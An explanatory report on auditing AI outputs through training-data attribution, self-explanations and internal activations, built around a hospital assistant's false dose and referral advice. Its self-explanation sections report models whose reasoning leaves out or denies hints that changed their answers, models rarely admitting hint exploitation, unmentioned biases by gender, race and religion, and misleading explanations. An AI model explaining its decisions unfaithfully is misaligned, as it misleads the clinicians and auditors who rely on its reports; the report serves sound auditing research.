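The training pages that match an output's wording may not be the ones that influenced it. When a model states a drug's dose, a page containing the exact sentence may have had almost no effect, because the model learned the dose from hundreds of other pages. A page about a similar drug may also have influenced the answer without sharing any of its wording.

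### Searching for the same wording

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, presented the first system that searches a model's full training data while the user waits. It works with the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, this amounts to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The system has five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence.
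2. Keep the rarest ones. The system multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This favours long stretches and unusual words.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches into one highlight, and excerpts from the same document into one entry.
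5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards a document for sharing distinctive words with the user's question and the model's answer.

Reading through 4.6 trillion tokens for every answer would take far too long, so the system uses an index sorted in advance. Each token in the training data marks the start of a passage that runs to the end of the data. The index lists these passages in alphabetical order but stores only their starting positions. To look up "may take up to 40 mg", the system goes to where the phrase belongs in that order. If the phrase occurs in the data, all the passages that begin with it are next to each other there. If it doesn't, one of the two neighbouring passages has the longest matching beginning, so a single lookup also finds the longest partial match.

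In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds. On a scale from 0 to 3, a human expert rated the relevance of the top document at 1.90 and the top five at 1.43. After Liu and colleagues adjusted the settings, GPT-4o gave ratings of 1.82 and 1.50. These ratings measure only whether a document is on the same topic. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. For example, a page that matches "up to 40 mg a day" might quote the figure to correct it.

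### False matches and missed copies

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that merging can produce a highlighted stretch that never occurs as a whole in the training data. If one page contains "adults over 65 may take up to" and another contains "may take up to 40 mg a day", the system would highlight the entire false sentence "adults over 65 may take up to 40 mg a day". An investigator therefore has to search for the whole sentence separately.

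Exact search also misses copies. According to *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), which used the same kind of index, a different comma, quotation mark or line break is enough to hide a copy, so a count of matches is only a minimum. A count of zero also needs checking, because an index that is out of service returns no matches. To check, the investigator can search for a phrase known to be in the data.

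Small substitutions can also disrupt tracing. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, and on passages longer than 15 tokens the true source no longer ranked first. Tracing could miss the source of a dosing text in the same way if the model had replaced one drug's name with another's.

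When the output is a recommendation, the matching text may do little to explain the decision. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B and found few verbatim matches. Most were in the reasoning around a judgment, and hardly any were in the judgment itself. A search on the advice against referral might likewise find sources only for the medical background.

### Influence functions

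The direct way to find out whether a document caused an answer is to remove it, train the model again and compare. With 3.2 billion documents, this would take 3.2 billion training runs. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result from the finished model. In the form given by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, the influence of a training document z on an output z′ is:

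$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta^*, z')^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta^*, z)$$

- **θ\*** stands for the weights of the finished model.
- **𝓛** is the loss, a number that is low when the model gives a text a high probability.
- **∇𝓛** is the gradient, a list that shows for every weight how the loss on a text would change if that weight increased slightly.
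- **H** is the Hessian, a table that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
- **⊤** turns the first list on its side, so that the formula multiplies the entries in pairs and adds the results.

A positive score means that the document made the output more probable.

A two-weight model shows what the Hessian contributes. Suppose the gradient for the output is (2, 1), and the training loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, so that H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Document A has the gradient (2, 0) and document B has (0, 3). Without the Hessian, A scores 4 and B scores 3. With it, A scores 4/4 = 1 and B scores 3/1 = 3, so B is the more influential document. A's score falls because the rest of the training data tightly constrains the first weight.

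For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion times a billion entries, so no computer can store or invert it. The formula also assumes that training stopped at a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models. A common remedy, called damping, adds a small constant to the diagonal of H so that an inverse exists, but this changes what the formula measures.

### How well the estimates predict retraining

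Researchers can test influence estimates by actually removing data. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *FrED* (2026) describes, uses many models trained on different random subsets of the data:

$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\left(\{f(S_j)\},\ \Big\{\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\Big\}\right)$$

Here f(S_j) is the output of the model trained on subset S_j, and τ_i is the estimated influence of document i. The rank correlation ρ is 1 if the summed estimates put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and about 0 if they order them no better than chance.

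Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, trained the small model GPT-2 further on Wikipedia text, repeated this 400 times with different subsets, and compared four methods:

| Method | How it avoids the exact calculation | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Works backwards through every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Divides the training run into a few segments and treats the Hessian and gradients as constant within each | 0.39 |
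| EK-FAC | Uses only the finished model and builds an approximate Hessian for each layer from smaller tables | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Uses only the finished model, compresses the gradients and estimates the Hessian from them | 0.18 |

MAGIC predicts retraining almost perfectly here, but it needs the intermediate states of the training run. Developers of models such as Llama and Qwen publish only the final weights, so outsiders can use MAGIC only on further training they do themselves. EK-FAC needs less information, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used it to extend influence estimates to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The methods practical for very large training sets are therefore the ones that predicted retraining worst.

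### Do the methods find the right documents?

Most tests of larger models avoid repeated retraining by having researchers decide which documents ought to be influential and check whether a method finds them. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024; EMNLP 2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues further trained two 7-billion-parameter models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, then tried to trace harmful answers back to the harmful examples. When half the examples were harmful, influence methods identified the source for Llama 2 with at least 92.5% accuracy. When only 8% were harmful, the best influence method was 7.3% accurate. A simpler method, which looks for training examples with similar activations, reached 97.7%.

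Li and colleagues blame the poor results on approximation errors, uncertainty about whether training has converged, and the definition of influence, which tracks changes in weights rather than behaviour. In their experiment, harmful and harmless training examples moved Llama 2's weights by the same distance, but the harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests it fulfilled to 91%, while the harmless ones left it below 1%. Their accuracy figures depend on the assumption that examples of the same kind are the most influential. They also trained models on the examples each method selected, and the activation method's selection worked better on two of three datasets.

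In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) got better results with influence methods on a task similar to the dosage case. They changed names in training passages, for example from Microsoft to Google, so that the passages taught consistent falsehoods and shared fewer words with the question. For Llama 3.1 8B, a gradient method placed 63% of the relevant passages among its top 50, compared with 31% for the word search BM25. Comparing activations also found 63%, with less computation. No method did best on all of the benchmark's tasks.

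Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, investigated why such results conflict. They taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one, and changed one property of the data at a time. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of them that EK-FAC found fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and the share that TRAK, another gradient method, found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. BM25 did well throughout, but comparing activations, which did best in Li and colleagues' tests, did badly.

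Part of the problem is that a few tokens in a document usually carry the fact, and the standard score averages over all of them. The usual loss also weakens the signal from tokens that the model has learned well. If p is the probability the model gives the right token, then:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{log-odds}}$$

When a model gives an output a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the usual loss is only a hundredth of the gradient of the log-odds loss. Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds loss and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens. With these changes, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

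They also ran a removal test on a separate set of facts. After they deleted the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and retrained the model, its accuracy on those facts fell by 30% with the standard scores and by 46% with the corrected ones. This is good evidence that the corrected scores identify documents the model needed. However, the main experiments used single-token answers and facts that the model learned in further training, and facts from pretraining may be harder to trace.

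### Reversing the question

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make a given output more probable and the other to make it less probable. They then measure the loss on each training passage under both copies and rank the passages whose loss differs most as the most influential.

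To check the ranking, they removed the top passages for four outputs and retrained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch each time, using only 2 million tokens of literature. The loss on the outputs rose more than when they removed passages chosen by BM25 or two other methods. On factual text from Wikipedia, BM25 was better at finding the single most influential passage, according to a less compute-intensive measure that avoids retraining. The method's score also leaves out the direction of the difference, so it wouldn't show whether a page had pushed the model towards 40 mg or away from it.

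### Influential documents that don't state the fact

Sindlinger and colleagues removed every training sentence with a particular property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained a second model without them. This confirmed which abilities depended on those sentences. They then tested whether influence methods could identify the sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but did not always contain the property. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which influential passages more closely matched the passages that state the fact as models grew.

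If a method flags a document as influential but the document lacks the fact, the method may be wrong or the document may be a real indirect cause. Only retraining can distinguish the two, and even then, removing one document at a time can mislead. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) warns that influence functions, like ContextCite, may miss redundant sentences. The paper reports training 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed to validate its use of influence scores, but cautions that this doesn't show that the scores predict the size of a removal's effect.

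### Methods that disagree

Two auditors who trace the same output with different methods can attribute it to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. The methods belong to four families, which rely on gradients, the model's internal states, text similarity as judged by a separate model, or shared words.

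One test used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used text similarity. The pattern hardly changed from model to model, so the families seem to measure different things, though the comparison doesn't show which family is right.

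Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. For example, a developer could choose one that traces a false dose to the public web instead of to data it bought. Auditors can guard against this by registering their methods in advance and using methods from at least two families. Agreement between two gradient methods adds little evidence because both start from the same information.

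### Tracing the false dose

Suppose the assistant ran on a model with public training data and wrote, "Adults over 65 may take up to 40 mg a day." An auditor searches the data for the sentence together with the drug's name, tries variants such as "40mg", and finds twelve copies of an outdated leaflet containing this false claim. There may be more copies that her search missed. The model is now more likely to have learned the figure than to have invented it, but it might have answered 40 mg without the leaflet.

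An influence score would add an estimate of which pages mattered, including pages with different wording. A general page about the drug could score highly just because it is about the same subject. To filter out such pages, the auditor can borrow a comparison from Sindlinger and colleagues and subtract a document's influence on the correct sentence from its influence on the false one:

$$\Delta \mathcal{I}(z) = \mathcal{I}(z, \text{"40 mg"}) - \mathcal{I}(z, \text{"20 mg"})$$

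With invented scores, the result might look like this:

| Training document | Influence on "40 mg" | Influence on "20 mg" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated leaflet with the 40 mg limit | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Page on a similar drug with a 40 mg limit | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| General page on the drug, with no dose | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.01 |

The page on the similar drug would not have turned up in a search for this drug's name. Its high score suggests that the model may have generalised from related drugs as well as repeating the leaflet. If so, deleting the leaflet might not be enough.

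The auditor has to establish from a dosing reference that 40 mg is wrong, because the match and the score don't show this. The match and the score also can't prove that the model would answer 20 mg without these pages. To test that, the developer would have to remove all twelve copies and the related pages, retrain the model and ask again. This would have to be done more than once, because training involves chance and two runs on the same data can produce different answers.

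### When the training data is secret

Most auditors can't trace outputs to training data because most developers don't release that data. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what outsiders can do when the model itself is closed. They trained substitute models on the same data as the target model and used them to calculate influence scores. These scores were close to the target's own when the substitute had the same general design, but not when the design differed, even if the substitute also learned from the target's answers.

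All of these experiments assumed full access to the training data. Zhang and colleagues explain that the task makes no sense without it, since there are no documents to score. The remaining option is membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a particular text. An auditor who suspects the leaflet could try this, but she would have to find it first, and a positive result would not show that the leaflet caused the answer.

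The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish detailed summaries of their training data. Auditors might learn from a summary that the data included medical websites, but they can't search the summary for a specific training sentence or calculate a gradient from it.

A developer could also let others search its training data without releasing it, since OLMoTrace works for any model whose provider holds the full training set. Auditors would need evidence that the index is complete, and the developer would have to keep the results from exposing personal data or copyrighted text. Until a developer offers this, a hospital using a closed model can correct this one dose in the context, but it can't find out which other doses the model learned from the same leaflet.

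## Asking the model for its reasons

A clinician who wants to know why the assistant advised against referral will probably ask the assistant. Its reply is a self-explanation, a model's own statement of why it answered as it did. Self-explanations are easy to get, require no access to the model's weights and are written in plain language. But the model produces them the same way it produces any other text, so the hospital has to treat them as claims that need testing.

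### Reasons after the answer and before it

If the clinician asks for a reason after the assistant has answered, the advice is already in the context and the model writes a reason that fits it. That reason may have played no part in producing the advice. Claude's account of carrying the 1 when it added 36 and 59 was this kind of explanation. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between candidates with short profiles. The models named something missing from a rejected profile in 21% of cases when they weren't asked for reasons, and in 73% when asked directly. Their choices were about as accurate in both conditions. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile contained the fact that the model called missing.

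A chain of thought comes before the answer and becomes part of the context, so it can affect the answer. A model may be unable to solve a complex problem without one. But the chain of thought can still leave out the cause of the answer. Suppose the earlier doctor's note led the assistant to describe the patient's symptoms as mild. The advice would then follow from the written reasoning, but someone reading that reasoning could not learn about the note from it.

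The model's answer may also be determined before it writes anything. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used a model's activations, recorded before it began to reason, to predict whether it would use a hint. Their predictions were about as good as those of a language model that had read the full reasoning.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reports what drove the decision, and causal faithfulness if the decision depends on the written reasoning. The reasoning about mild symptoms would have causal faithfulness but not explanatory faithfulness. A reason written after the answer can have only explanatory faithfulness, because it comes too late to affect the decision.

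### Planting a hint

To check whether a model reports a cause, researchers have to know what the cause was, so they plant one. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes a recent version for multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Add a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a professor believes it is correct, and ask again.
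3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Work out the share of these cases in which the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

Young reports that Turpin and colleagues found that such hints changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports a manual review of 1,040 biased answers, in which the models almost never mentioned the bias.

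In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to two models trained to reason at length. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer explanations were not more likely to be complete. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they acknowledged doing so in fewer than 2% of cases. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some reasoning models have used a hint while denying that they saw one.

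Those two models date from early 2025. Young tested 12 models with public weights on 498 questions and collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with an overall rate of 69.7%. Size explained little of the variation, but the kind of hint made a large difference:

| What the hint claimed | Share of cases in which the model acknowledged it |
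|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9% |
| A data tag marks this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

If the pattern carries over to medicine, an assistant would be less likely to acknowledge that it deferred to a senior colleague than that it used a leaked answer. An auditor of the referral advice would mostly be looking for deference.

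These rates also depend on how the hints are worded and what counts as an acknowledgement, so no single figure from these tests can serve as a model's rate of honest explanation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost double its earlier result. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9% when a judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and 97.3% under a second procedure that counted any reference to the professor's opinion.

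A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but the prompt told them to select exactly one option, which did little to encourage discussion of anything else. Either way, a hospital whose vendor displays only the final answer will miss most acknowledgements of the hint.

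### What a missing mention means

Planted-hint tests may overstate how often explanations are unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any short text has to omit some causes, so an explanation that leaves out the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. With three small models, the usual test classed at least 80% of the reasoning texts as unfaithful in every setting. When they replaced those texts with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. The reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it didn't name the hint.

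Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 answers to each question. If n of them followed the hint and c of those acknowledged it, the chance of finding at least one acknowledgement among k answers is:

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For example, if 4 of 20 answers acknowledge the hint, an auditor who reads five of them at random has a 72% chance of seeing at least one acknowledgement. With the professor hint, reading 16 answers raised this chance to about 90% for one model, but it stayed below 50% for the other two. Reading more answers barely raised the chance when the hint was in a data tag or a visual mark.

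The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations is sound, but it matters less to the clinician, who reads only one explanation. If it omits the note that determined the advice, she will misjudge the advice whether the explanation is incomplete or unfaithful. Repeated sampling is useful to auditors, since one of 16 explanations may name a factor that the other 15 leave out.

### Factors that models never mention

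Models' explanations also leave out causes of their answers when nobody has planted a hint in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary prompts. Models trained to reason at length produced it less often than others, but still produced some.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automatic search for factors that influence a model's decisions but that it rarely gives as reasons. They applied it to seven models that decided on job applicants, loans and university admissions. A separate language model read 30 sample applications for each task and proposed factors that might matter. Software then wrote two versions of each application, one emphasising the factor and the other removing or reversing it, and the tested model decided on both. A factor counted as unmentioned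 if it shifted decisions significantly and the model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed between versions.

The significance test, McNemar's test, uses only the flips. Suppose that of 2,500 loan applications, a model approves 226 only when the applicant belongs to a minority religion and 134 only when the applicant belongs to the majority religion. The effect is the difference divided by the total, (226 − 134)/2,500, or about 3.7 percentage points. The test statistic is:

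$$\chi^2=\frac{(226-134)^2}{226+134}\approx 23.5$$

Chance produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and Arcuschin and colleagues set a stricter limit because they tested many factors. The two counts are invented, but 3.7 points is the effect they found for Claude Sonnet 4, which cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped decisions. In one pair of applications with identical finances, its explanations described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Each explanation referred to a real feature of the application, so a loan officer who saw only one would have had no reason to doubt it.

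In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women by roughly 3 to 5 points without citing gender, and five favoured applicants whose names or affiliations suggested that they were Black. Some models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift and leave others to judge whether it is unfair. An edit can change more than the intended factor. The paper's quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors for this reason, but some flawed edits may have passed.

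The search can miss factors too. When the researchers instructed a model to apply a bias and hide it, the search found 85% of these biases. It also tests only factors that the proposing model suggests, so a hospital would need to add its own candidates, such as the opinion of an earlier doctor.

### Ratings that follow the wording

Models also report on themselves, such as how confident they are or how well a task is going. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether such reports stay the same when only the wording around the task changes. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. At each step, they rated their strain from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool that was described as clearing internal buffers and restoring a neutral state, but it did nothing for the task.

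After the models used this tool, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect. In two of the four models, the effect persisted even under instructions to ignore such language and report only on the task's progress.

The test covers a model's ratings of its own state, not its reasons for a decision, so it doesn't measure how often statements such as "I advised against referral because the tests were normal" are wrong. It does suggest caution with statements about progress or certainty. If the hospital's assistant reported more confidence after using a tool labelled "clinical verification", the label alone might explain the change.

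### Explanations that help predict the model

Planted-hint tests become less informative as models stop following the hints, because fewer changed answers are left to examine. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. It presents the strongest evidence so far in favour of self-explanations.

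In their test, a model decides on one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, sees the case and the decision and predicts what the first model will decide on a similar case. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

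$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the predictor's accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.33. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means that explanations made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on health, business and ethics, with five models as predictors. Each pair consisted of real records that differed in at most two features, which avoids the odd texts that random edits can produce. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. This also held when the predictors read chains of thought instead of explanations written for users.

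A sensible explanation might help a predictor whoever wrote it. To test this, the researchers took five families of related models, such as Gemma 3 and GPT-5, and swapped each explanation for one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. This is evidence that models can report something about their decisions that outsiders cannot work out from the answer. However, the advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones, so most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could have supplied.

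About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. NSG was lowest on such dilemmas, at 6.0%, and highest on diabetes, at 42.8%.

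These results are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues. An explanation that correctly reports the weight of chest pain and blood pressure will improve most predictions of the model's decisions, even if a factor missing from the explanation changes 4% of them. NSG is an average, and Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. They tested mainly yes-or-no decisions on short structured profiles, which are easier to compare than advice based on a long patient file.

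### Judging an explanation by its use

*From Plausible to Actionable*, a July 2026 position paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, questions whether existing tests of faithfulness suit self-explanations, and gives three reasons. First, a model can answer the same input differently from run to run. Second, trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can change an answer, so a change after an edit may have nothing to do with the edit's meaning. Third, when researchers delete the words that an explanation cites, the model may rely on what it learned in training, or refuse to answer because the text has become strange.

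Repeated runs and control edits can deal with much of this. Rastogi, for example, inserted the fact that a model had called missing and, in a separate run, an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In one group of three models, the fact moved the choice to the edited candidate more often than the irrelevant sentence did. When only one of the two edits had this effect, it was the fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. A second group of models and a version with more candidates did not confirm the result, so it remains uncertain whether such reasons influence the model's choice. The objection about deleted words can also count against the explanation. As Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves note, if the answer stays the same without the words that supposedly caused it, the explanation may have been wrong.

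They propose also judging self-explanations by their actionability, or whether the explanations help people make better decisions. For instance, an assistant could present the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. They say actionability complements faithfulness but can't replace it, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

An explanation can also be true and still fail the person who acts on it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. Their assets exceed the limit and they own a suitable home, either of which is enough for a refusal. The model Gemma-4-12B attributed the refusal to their assets alone. If the family reduced their assets and applied again, the agency would still refuse them because of the home.

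Arunkumar V asked 20 models to explain refusals by seven rule systems. In 37% of the explanations that fully named at least one true reason, the applicant would still have been refused after changing the facts named. The strongest commercial models did much better, with 92% to 99% of their explanations naming facts whose change could reverse the decision. Weaker models did better when asked for every rule that applied. The explicit rules allowed an exact check of these explanations. The hospital has no such rules for its assistant's own advice, so it must edit the file and run the assistant again to find out whether a suggested change would work.

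### Training models to report what influenced them

Developers could also train models to give better explanations. Cheah and colleagues inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question and observed whether the model's answer changed. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that he wants to be helpful. If "secretly" is inserted, the model might answer that he wants to take credit, and a faithful explanation would then mention that word. The researchers trained a model by rewarding it for mentioning the insertion if it had changed the answer and for omitting it if it had not.

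They scored the models by the correlation between influence and mention. Suppose 50 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the explanations mention 40 of those 50 and 10 of the other 50. The correlation is:

$$\phi=\frac{40\times 40-10\times 10}{\sqrt{50\times 50\times 50\times 50}}=0.6$$

A model that mentioned every insertion, or none, would score 0. The measure is therefore stricter than a planted-hint test, which includes only hints that changed the model's answer and so cannot detect false admissions of influence.

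For two models with 8 billion parameters, the score rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on questions left out of training. Simpler training taught the models to predict which insertions would change their answers, but they still didn't mention these insertions when explaining their answers.

The improvement transferred poorly between the two kinds of insertion. Llama 3.1 showed some transfer from random words to user opinions but none in the opposite direction, and Qwen3 showed none in either direction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also warns that gains on one measure of faithfulness may not appear on another. An auditor who receives a model trained this way should test it on influences that the developer didn't train it to report.

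### What an auditor may record

An auditor can record a stated reason as text the model produced, along with the model version, the question, the number of runs and whether the provider supplied the full reasoning or a summary. She may also be able to record something about what caused the output, depending on what else she has tested.

Silence is weak evidence unless she knows how often the model acknowledges what influences it. Suppose she considers it as likely as not that the earlier doctor's note affected the advice, and the reasoning doesn't mention the note. If p is her initial probability and a is the rate at which the model acknowledges such influences, the probability becomes:

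$$P(\text{influence}\mid\text{no mention})=\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)}$$

This assumes that the model never claims an influence that wasn't there. The probability falls from 50% to only 43% if the acknowledgement rate is 25%, but to 9% if the rate is 90%. Published rates come from multiple-choice questions with planted hints, so she would have to measure the rate herself by adding notes to test files.

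| What the assistant wrote | What the auditor may record | What she may not record without further tests |
|---|---|---|
| Its reasoning refers to the earlier doctor's note | The note was in the context, and is the first passage to delete | The note caused the advice |
| Its reasoning never refers to the patient's postcode | No mention in a stated number of runs | The postcode had no effect |
| It denies having used the note | The denial | The advice was independent of the note |
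| It cites the guideline | The guideline supports the advice, if she has checked the passage | The assistant bases its advice on the guideline |
| It reports high confidence | The rating, and the wording that preceded it | The advice is likely to be right |

She may record a broader finding if she has measured it on the hospital's own cases, for example that explanations raised the accuracy of predictions from 0.70 to 0.80 over several hundred pairs of files. This would support using the explanations to predict how the assistant generally behaves, but it would not establish why the assistant advised against referral for this patient.

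## Reading the model's internal activity

A model produces its stated reasons the same way it produces its answers, so an auditor who wants independent evidence has to examine the model's internal activations. A hospital using a closed model can get these only with the provider's help. In the case of the patient who takes two buses to her appointment, the auditor wants to know whether the assistant estimates her income and whether that estimate changes the treatment it suggests.

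| Tool | What goes in | What the tool computes | What comes out | What would show the reading to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations from texts with known labels | A weighted sum that separates the labels | The probability of one chosen property | The probe fails on texts from a new source |
| Logit lens | One activation | The model's final output step, applied early | A ranked list of tokens | Swapping a listed concept for another leaves the answer unchanged |
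| Sparse autoencoder | One activation | A few features that add up to the activation | Features with strengths, which people then name | A feature is inactive on new texts that fit its name |
| Attribution graph | One prompt and its answer | How features affect each other in a substitute model | A diagram of steps | Suppressing a step in the real model lacks the predicted effect |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | A second model's reply | An answer in words | The oracle misses facts that researchers planted |
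| Natural-language autoencoder | One activation | A description, and a reconstruction from it | A description in words | Deleting a claim from the description doesn't worsen the reconstruction |

### Linear probes

To build a probe for income, a researcher collects messages from patients whose income she knows and records the model's activations. She then fits weights w and a constant b so that this formula gives a high probability for low-income patients and a low one for the rest:

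$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here h is the activation. If h is (2, −1), w is (1.5, 0.5) and b is −1, the weighted sum plus b is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

Probes take little compute, but each one measures only the property its builder chose. A probe can also be accurate for the wrong reason. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained 20 copies of the open model Qwen3-8B to each keep a word secret, such as "leaf" or "moon". A probe identified the word almost perfectly from the copies' activations, even when the copies were answering unrelated questions. However, the training and test data included activations from the same copies, so the probe may have recognised the copy rather than the word. Similarly, an income probe could learn to recognise messages from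 a clinic in a poor district instead of income. The auditor should therefore test it on clinics absent from its training data.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens applies a model's last step, which turns the final activation into token probabilities, to an activation from an earlier layer. This works reasonably well in late layers and poorly in early ones, because the layers don't all encode information in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens:

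$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

In this formula, h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, norm rescales it, and W_U is the model's table for turning activations into token scores. The table J_ℓ records how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer at the same position and all later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The lens therefore lists words the activation would tend to make the model write at some point, not only the next word. Without J_ℓ, the formula gives the logit lens.

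In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the lens listed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine" and finally "seven" in later ones. None of these words appeared in the output.

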